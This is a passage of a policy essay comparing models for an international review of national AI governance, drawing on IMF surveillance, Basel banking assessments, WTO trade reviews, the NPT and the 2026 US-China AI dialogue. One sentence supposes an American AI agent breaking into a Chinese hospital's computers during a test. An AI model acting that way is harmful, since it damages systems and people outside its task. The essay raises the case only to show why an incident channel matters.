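A universal timetable prevents governments from choosing whom to review, but they can still be selective in what they say. The three states that the UN draws by lot for each review do not correct for this, because they mainly compile the report and have no special role in the questioning. An AI review would need questions from people who do not represent a government, such as the panel of specialists in the illustrative design.

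### The International Monetary Fund: professional staff, unequal owners

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the economies of all 191 of its members (Bretton Woods Committee, *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review*, 2026). IMF economists visit each country, usually once a year, and write a report for the executive board. Because staff write the assessment, the IMF is a good test of whether an independent secretariat avoids the favouritism of diplomats.

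The IMF promises "evenhanded" rather than identical treatment. Its *Evenhandedness of Fund Surveillance* (2016) explains that countries in similar circumstances should receive similar treatment, though someone still has to judge which countries are similar.

Complaints about how evenly the IMF reviews its members date back to at least 1995. In February of that year, according to *Evenhandedness of Surveillance*, some of the IMF's directors wanted closer scrutiny of larger members, whose policies affected everyone else. The IMF later set up an Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from management. Its 2014 report, *Recurring Issues from a decade of evaluation*, counts 18 findings of real or perceived unequal treatment in ten evaluations.

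One evaluation found that before the 2008 financial crisis, IMF staff repeatedly warned smaller advanced and emerging economies that risks were building up, but gave upbeat messages to the largest financial centres, which were similarly vulnerable. In another evaluation, nearly half of the staff who led missions to advanced countries admitted feeling political pressure to be less candid.

Deletions or corrections appeared in 93% of IMF staff reports on advanced countries and in a smaller share of those on poor countries. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because governments may ask the IMF to remove information that could disturb markets, and rich countries have more of that information and more officials to check the text.

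The evaluators found few outright cases of unequal treatment, and much of their evidence comes from surveys and interviews. An outside study for the IMF's 2014 review also found no systematic bias, though it did find a widespread and lasting belief that bias existed. These results are consistent with the staff's admissions, because an economist who expects a complaint may soften a sentence before anyone else sees it, and a comparison of published reports could easily miss the change.

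Size alone does not protect a country from bias. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF accused of anti-China bias* (2013) quotes the evaluators' finding that influential members' frustration over China's exchange rate helped shape IMF policy on currency reserves. China then had about 4% of IMF votes, while the United States had almost 17%.

How gently the IMF treats a country seems to depend more on the country's influence inside the organization than on the size of its economy. European countries together have far more votes than China, and every head of the IMF has been European. According to The Japan Times' *Airing IMF's dirty laundry* (2016), staff sometimes noticed booming credit and large external deficits in Europe before its debt crisis but played down what they implied. GlobalCapital's *Back to the future as IMF shrugs off Greek debacle* quotes the evaluators' conclusion that the IMF's handling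 of the crisis fed a perception that it "treated Europe differently".

Leniency towards one member can also weaken the reviews of others. In *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?*, Collyns (2026) criticises an IMF statement on the United States for avoiding subjects such as the cancellation of energy investments that the government had already approved. He doubts that blunter words would have changed much in Washington, but argues that when the IMF looks soft on its largest member, other members start to doubt its analysis and it loses influence with them.

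The IMF has tried two remedies that an AI secretariat could copy. It compiles a yearly table of every change governments have requested to its reports, so its directors can see who asks for the most. Since 2016 it has also had a framework for handling complaints about unequal treatment. Staff compare what went into each review, such as the size and experience of the team and the depth of the analysis, and allow for the risks the country poses. In 2024 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the framework still left open important questions about its application.

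Neither remedy changes who controls the organization. An AI secretariat would face the same pressure if it depended on one or two governments for most of its budget or its best model testers.

### Bank rules: one text for everyone

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions. (It is unrelated to the Basel Institute that publishes the money laundering index.) The committee sets minimum standards for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The standards have no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own rules.

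In 2012 the Committee began to compare these rules with its own text. A team of experts from other members goes through the rules section by section and considers how much each difference matters for large international banks. It then grades the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, though there is no penalty for a bad grade.

In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" overall and the United States "largely compliant". The EU had done well on 12 of the 14 parts of the standard. It got one of its two bad grades for deliberately exempting many derivative contracts with industrial companies, governments and pension funds from a Basel rule. The rule requires banks to hold capital against losses if the other party to a contract becomes less creditworthy. The EU made the exemption so that these customers could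 insure themselves against price changes more cheaply.

The EU kept the exemption even when it revised its bank rules in 2024. It had also departed from the text by letting banks hold less capital against loans to small firms, and it extended this discount in 2019. European legislators evidently cared more about keeping credit cheap than about the grade.

The American result shows how a common text can clash with national law. The United States received a poor grade on securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable securities, partly because the Basel text relied on credit ratings. Congress had told regulators to stop relying on these ratings after rating agencies gave top marks to securities that failed in the financial crisis. The United States did not change its law, but in the same month as the grade, the Committee revised its standard and included a formula close to the American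 one for countries that do not use ratings.

Two other members, China and Brazil, amended their rules during their assessments, and both received the top grade in 2013. Grading against a single text thus seems to get governments to close gaps they don't mind closing, but to have much less effect on an exception that a powerful legislature wants to keep.

The grades also don't measure how many banks a jurisdiction's rules cover. The Basel text applies only to internationally active banks. The EU applies its rules to thousands of smaller banks as well, which the United States largely does not, but this doesn't raise the EU's grade. A grade for AI laws could mislead in the same way if one country's testing duty were slightly weaker than another's but covered many more developers.

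### Allowances for poorer states

Poorer countries need some relief if the same questions apply to everyone. The WTO allows least-developed countries a longer interval between reviews, takes account of their difficulties in preparing reports, and offers technical help on request. It also reviews some neighbours together, such as the members of the East African Community.

An AI review could do much the same. The secretariat could draft a poor country's answers from public sources for officials to correct, pay for its delegation to travel, and hold one hearing for several neighbouring countries. But staff who help write a country's answers should not also write the factual report on it, or they would be assessing their own work.

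The objection is that such allowances tend to become permanent. The United Nations created the category of least-developed countries in 1971 with 25 members. By the end of 2024, only eight countries had left it and 44 remained. Many of those 44 are still very poor, and the UN regularly checks whether countries still qualify, so the benefits may not be what kept them there. The WTO's broader category of "developing" members has a bigger weakness because countries declare their own status. China, the world's largest exporter, still claims developing status, although it announced in 2025 that it would no longer seek new special treatment in WTO negotiations.

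Income is also a poor guide to how much a country matters for AI. Ethiopia is a least-developed country, but it has sold several hundred megawatts of cheap hydroelectric power to cryptocurrency miners. If an AI company made a similar deal, Ethiopia could soon host one of the largest clusters in Africa and still qualify for the longest interval between reviews.

A better allowance would end automatically. A poor country could have a hearing every six years instead of every three until it had a data centre above 10 megawatts or a training run above 10^25 operations. During that time it would still send the yearly update, even if only to confirm that nothing had changed. Once it passed either threshold, it would move to the ordinary cycle but keep its right to receive help.

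The World Internet Conference's idea of varying responsibilities by level of development makes sense for expensive duties, such as running a testing institute, but less sense for a duty to tell other governments what is in the country.

### What should count as size?

Customs records measure a country's share of world trade fairly well, but there is no equally obvious measure of a country's size in AI. A rule could be based on the compute located in a country, the compute its companies own, or the models its developers release.

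Malaysia shows how much the choice matters. Foreign companies have built many large data centres there, especially in the state of Johor, near Singapore. The number of AI chips they hold is not public, so suppose it is 300,000, of which Malaysian companies own 20,000. With 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the three measures would give:

| Measure | Malaysia's share | Its place in the world |
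|---|---|---|
| Compute located there | 300,000 ÷ 20.2 million = 1.5% | Eighth or higher |
| Compute its companies own | 20,000 ÷ 20.2 million = 0.1% | Uncertain, perhaps outside the top twenty |
| Notable models released in a year | 0%, if it released none | Level with more than 170 other countries |

The UN panel estimates that the United States and China host 90% of known compute. If the same is true of chips, all other countries share the remaining 10%, and at most six of them can have 1.5% or more of the world total. Malaysia, with 1.5%, would therefore rank eighth at worst by chip location. That would make it one of the countries that others most need to question, whereas a count of models would put it in the group with the fewest reviews.

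Each measure suits a different part of the review. Location shows which government can inspect a data centre or cut off its power. Ownership shows which government can give orders to the company that owns the data centre, often including orders about its sites abroad. Models matter most for safety policy, because the developer's home country usually has the best chance of making the developer test a model or delay a release.

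They also differ in how well anyone can measure them. Ownership would be the easiest to count today, because researchers have already traced most frontier chips to their owners, but a company could change the figures by moving its chips to a foreign subsidiary. Counting models is simple, but the total depends on which models researchers consider notable, and a modest model gets the same weight as the most capable one.

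The fairest rule may be to use all three. Any country in the top twenty on at least one measure would have a hearing every three years, and the rest every six. In theory this could put 60 countries on the shorter cycle, but the lists would overlap a great deal. If 30 qualified, the yearly number of hearings would be:

30 ÷ 3 + 163 ÷ 6 = 10 + 27.2 ≈ 37

That is a little over half of the 64 hearings needed to review every country every three years, but still well above what the WTO manages. Joint hearings for neighbouring countries would reduce the number further. Countries with no large data centres or advanced developers could also answer in writing, unless another member asked for a hearing.

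## Should the major AI powers be treated differently?

The United States and China should probably answer the same questions as every other state, but more often and in more detail. Neither is likely to agree to that soon. Some people want stricter review for these two countries because most of the world's known compute, and much of the risk, is there. Others would accept lighter review because the two governments might otherwise stay out. Still others think Washington and Beijing should deal with each other directly, outside any common review.

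### Stricter review

A gap in American rules on testing AI models could affect users of American models in almost every country, while few people outside Portugal may notice a similar gap in Portuguese rules. The United States and China can also handle more scrutiny, since they have thousands of officials and engineers who could help prepare for a hearing.

Leaders of large countries sometimes accept the premise of this argument. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), China's President Xi Jinping told Putin and Trump in Shenzhen in November that major countries "shoulder special responsibilities". He was speaking about world peace, however, and a government can claim special responsibilities without agreeing to let others judge how well it meets them.

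The most useful precedent comes from finance. After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF and the World Bank began to offer detailed reviews of countries' banks and financial markets. The reviews were voluntary, and the United States had not completed one when its housing market set off the crisis of 2008. In 2010 the IMF made the financial stability part compulsory every five years for 25 places whose financial sectors were large and closely tied to those elsewhere. It has since extended the requirement to 47 places, some of which are reviewed every ten years.

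The compulsory part covers the main near-term threats to stability, the quality of supervision, and the government's ability to handle a crisis. An AI review could ask similar questions of countries with a lot of compute. Officials would explain which dangers they expect from the largest models, how they supervise the developers, and how they would contain a model that was already causing harm. Other countries would answer only the basic questions.

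Both major powers have accepted this treatment in finance. The United States completed reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020, and China did so in 2011 and 2017. But the IMF's members were already bound by treaty to consult it about their economic policies, so its board could make the reviews compulsory without a new treaty. No AI body has this advantage. Making a review compulsory also does not make it candid, and the IMF has a record of softening its messages to its most influential members.

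China has also faced stricter review under a rule that applied only to it. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it had to accept a review every year for eight years and a final one in 2011, in addition to the ordinary trade policy reviews. Chinese officials considered this discriminatory and often declined to answer in writing. American trade officials complained that they learned little from the additional reviews.

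A rule for AI should therefore use a number instead of a list of names. If any state with more than 10% of the world's known compute had to answer the extra questions, the rule would today cover only the United States and China. A Gulf state that built enough data centres to pass the threshold would join them without a vote. Diplomatic rank would be a poor substitute for a compute threshold. Russia sat beside the United States and China in Shenzhen as another permanent member of the UN Security Council, but it has very little of the world's known AI compute.

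### Lighter review

The argument for reviewing powerful states more lightly is that they may not take part otherwise. Hardly anyone defends it as fair. The United States and China have the most to hide, including unreleased models, military projects and the locations of strategically important data centres. If they refuse a demanding review, the rest of the world learns nothing from them, whereas a few answers about published laws would at least be a start.

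Governments accepted a bargain of this kind in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member must let the IAEA check all its civil nuclear material. The five have no such duty, but each has made a "voluntary offer", under which it lists civil sites that the IAEA may inspect and can later take sites off the list. The American list has included more than 200 sites, but the IAEA inspects only a few of them because its budget is limited and it has more reason to spend the money elsewhere.

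These offers arose partly from a worry about commercial secrets that AI companies would recognize. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose them to spying, while their American competitors escaped both. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civil sites to the same inspections. The offer added little to what the world knew about American nuclear power, but it made the treaty easier for those countries to accept.

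The unequal rules still caused lasting resentment. India never joined the treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". China itself denounced the treaty as discriminatory before joining in 1992. Brazil joined in 1998 but still refuses the IAEA's more intrusive inspections, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

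Nearly every country nevertheless remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons get some assurance that their neighbours are not building them, help with civil nuclear power, and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. They have accepted unequal terms for more than fifty years because of these benefits. An AI review that was more lenient towards the United States and China would need to offer other countries a comparable benefit, such as help with testing models or a reliable supply of chips.

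The comparison has a more basic flaw. IAEA inspectors check whether a country is diverting civil nuclear material to make bombs. This check matters much less in a country that the treaty already allows to have bombs, so the exemption leaves most of the treaty's purpose intact. An AI review would examine how governments control the most powerful models, and most of those models come from the two countries that would be exempt.

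Lighter review may not be enough to keep a powerful state participating. The UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights imposes no grade or penalty, and the United States took part in 2010, 2015 and 2020. In 2025 the Trump administration, which had already stopped working with the Human Rights Council, refused to take part and sent no delegation to the hearing scheduled for 7 November. The Council could only express regret and postpone the review to 2026. The refusal followed a change of administration, although the procedure had hardly changed since the American hearing in 2020.

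An absent state can return, as Israel did in October 2013. It had missed its review that January, and allies including the United States had urged it to come back. But no other country has that kind of influence over the United States.

The closed annex in the illustrative design would let reviewers protect secrets without asking fewer questions. Any state could use it, though the United States and China would need it most. The annex addresses the more reasonable half of the argument for lighter review. It would not satisfy a government that objects to answering to an international body at all, and the major powers seem to share some of that objection. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that the declaration by China, Russia and the United States stressed state consent in its passage on international courts. A compulsory review could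 meet the same resistance, even though it is not a court.

### Dealing with each other directly

Supporters of direct talks point out that a serious AI accident in one of the two countries could be mistaken for an attack by the other. A hearing every three years would not help in the hours after an accident. *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, calls for regular contact to begin before the first AI crisis. In a November article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That topic is close to one of the six questions in the illustrative review, so direct talks could partly overlap with the review.

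The best evidence for this view comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear forces. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, but neither gave the IAEA comparable access to its weapons. Each accepted intrusive inspections because it got the same right in return. Rivals may therefore share information with each other that they would never share with 190 governments.

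However, direct deals depend heavily on political relations. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Contact between Washington and Beijing has also been unreliable. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not become regular.

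A private deal between Washington and Beijing would also give other countries little. They would not know what the two governments had told each other, even though both countries' models are in use on their territory. Washington and Beijing might also find it convenient to agree on things other governments would want to contest, such as how much compute anyone else may have.

Governments can hold direct talks and also take part in a common review. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own weapons while both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For AI, an incident line could handle emergencies and a review could cover the ordinary rules. The risk is that governments in direct talks would cite those talks as a reason to skip the review.

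### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xi visited Washington in September. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a communication channel for AI incidents, and another round of talks in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

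US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A common review would cover much of this too, with the main difference that other countries would also hear the answers, which they would not in bilateral talks.

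Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments were preparing to discuss safety while they were in dispute over the hardware they would be asked to count in an AI review.

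President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. China's account was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi called for joint work to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It goes further by covering military operations in general, but "major" and "involved" are undefined and open to very different interpretations.

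The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News says that Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September round of the dialogue, and that the next round was due on 27 November. It is unclear what the November round produced. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

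| Subject | What the two sides have agreed or announced | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Each side can alert the other to serious AI incidents | Which incidents count, what each side must share, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Regular exchanges, with a further round in November | The results of that round, and whether other countries will learn them |
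| Testing before release | The United States expects to exchange best practices | Whether either side will share test results or change its rules |
| Military AI | Humans should be involved in decisions, according to Bessent | Any written text, definitions or way to check |

The gaps in the incident channel are the most worrying, because it is supposed to work under pressure. InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, pointed out in September that the White House had given no starting date for the channel and had not defined the incidents it would cover. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still did not say who would staff it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, the developer might take days to notice. Officials would then have to decide whether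 the incident was "serious", and somebody in Beijing would have to be available to take the message. A rehearsal would show whether the channel works.

### Two objections to a common review

The United States has rejected international control of AI more firmly than talks with China. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. VOA quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and also reports his remarks in Shenzhen that the technology needs watching. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), a repost from The Epoch Times, reports that Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks are compatible if Trump would accept a modest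 deal with Xi but not rules from an international organization.

A review without grades or penalties would not regulate anyone, and the United States has accepted such reviews of its trade policy for decades. American officials could therefore join an AI review without giving up their position on regulation. They may still see it as the first step towards rules, especially if it belongs to the UN. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no power to regulate.

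Domestic politics could change the American position in either direction. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which one analyst thinks has made it harder for Trump to keep his promises to Xi. A Congress that wanted federal safety rules might give American delegates more to present at a hearing, but it might also contain more opponents of any deal with China.

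China speaks much more warmly about international governance. According to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), China's foreign ministry called again for international cooperation in November. For some years China has wanted the UN to be the main forum, and in July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

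This support is probably sincere, but it also suits China's interests. Most UN members are developing countries, and many of them share China's dislike of American chip controls. China can also support a forum without agreeing to answer its questions, as it showed when it withheld subsidy figures in its 2024 trade review. It is therefore very uncertain whether China would disclose its AI chips or large training runs, even under the UN.

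The choice of host is therefore a serious problem. A review at the UN would attract China but probably put off the United States, while one run by American allies would do the opposite. The WTO already includes both countries, but its members would have to agree to extend its trade reviews to AI safety, and they cannot currently agree on much smaller changes.

### Could other countries start without them?

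Middle powers are countries that have some international influence but cannot dominate, such as Canada, Japan, Brazil or the larger European states. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that they must act together or have others decide for them. Applying his argument to AI would mean reviewing one another's policies now and leaving places open for the two major powers.

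A coalition would also have some leverage, because it could require companies to provide information before selling in its markets, without going as far as the import bans in jurisdictional certification. Under the EU's AI Act, an American company that sells its models in Europe must already supply documents to the EU, even if the US government never attends a hearing. Few leading developers would give up the markets of Europe, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Brazil all at once.

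But conditions on market access put more pressure on companies than on governments. The coalition might learn how an American developer tested its latest model, but it would not learn what reviews of states are meant to find out: which official in Washington could stop the release, how many incident reports the government had received, and what it had done about them.

The major powers can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. A country that buys nearly all its AI chips from American firms would have to take such a threat seriously. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML's chip-printing machines, but it depends on the United States for its defence. A coalition would therefore be safer starting with requests for information and leaving import bans for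 later, if it used them at all.

The coalition behind the 1997 landmine treaty greatly changed its own members' conduct but had much less effect on the largest military powers. Canada led the negotiations, and more than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines. Russia has since laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, and in 2025 several European members began to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

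A middle-power review would have even less to examine at first, because most of these countries have few binding rules for AI developers. The early hearings would mostly compare strategies and voluntary guidance. The secretariat would still gain experience and learn which questions produce useful answers, and the hearings would give governments a reason to write the missing rules.

A major power can join late. China joined the WTO twelve years after trade reviews began and had its first review in 2006. It accepted a procedure others had designed because it wanted the trading rights that came with membership. An AI coalition would need to offer something the United States and China want as much, and access to information about Canadian or Brazilian AI policy is not enough.

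### A sum of coverage and depth

The choice between these arrangements involves a trade-off between how much of the world's compute a review covers and how closely it examines it. A simple formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

value = share of compute covered × depth of review

If groups of countries have reviews of different depth, the values for the groups are added together. Depth runs from 0, for no review, to 1, for a review in which outsiders can check every answer. The numbers below are invented, apart from the share of compute:

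- **Light review (0.2):** a hearing on published laws, using the government's own answers.
- **Moderate review (0.5):** the same, plus declarations about data centres and training runs, which the secretariat checks against trade data and satellite images.
- **Strict review (0.9):** all of this, plus inspections and confidential access to test results.

The United States and China have 90% of known compute between them, and everyone else has 10%.

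| Arrangement | The two major powers | Everyone else | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light review for all | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Strict review, without the two | 0 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Light for the two, strict for others | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Moderate for the two, light for others | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.47 |

A moderate review of the two major AI powers and a light review of other countries gives the best result. This is the reverse of the nuclear arrangement, where the major powers get the lighter review. Increasing the depth of review by 0.1 adds nine times as much value in the two major powers as in all other countries combined. A strict review limited to middle powers ranks last, with less than half the value of a light review that includes everyone.

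Moderate review for the United States and China beats strict review for the other countries as long as the two hold more than 70% of total compute. At 70%, both arrangements are worth 0.41. Including only China would help little. If the United States stayed out and China, with 15% of known compute, accepted moderate review, the value would be 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.095, about the same as strict review among middle powers.

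The table's weakest assumption is that the two powers would accept the review they are offered. Suppose that organizers can make only one offer, and that if the two refuse it, the other countries go ahead with light reviews worth 0.02. Compared with refusal, acceptance then adds 0.18 for a light offer and 0.45 for a moderate one. The moderate offer is better if its chance of acceptance is more than 0.18 ÷ 0.45 = 40% of the light offer's chance. For example, if the two had a 50% chance of accepting light review, organizers should ask for moderate review only if they thought its chance was above 20%.

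Current evidence suggests it would be lower. A moderate review would require both governments to declare their large training runs, and by mid-November they had not said publicly which accidents they would report to each other. The United States was absent from the human rights review, which shows that even light review is far from certain.

**Would the others stay?** In the arrangement worth 0.27, countries that together hold a tenth of the compute submit to inspections, while the two that hold the rest only answer questions. Many governments would find this insulting, and if they left, the value would fall to 0.18. The formula also counts countries only as subjects of review, so the arrangement worth 0.47 would lose just 0.02 if all but the two major powers left. That figure omits the loss of nearly all the governments that ask the questions, which would turn the review into another private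 dialogue between Washington and Beijing.

Compute is an imperfect measure of risk as well. An American company may train a model in Malaysia, and a model may do the most harm in a country with no large data centre. The formula also treats the depth of a review as fixed, but governments can ask more of a review once they trust the procedure, as they did when they extended trade reviews beyond goods.
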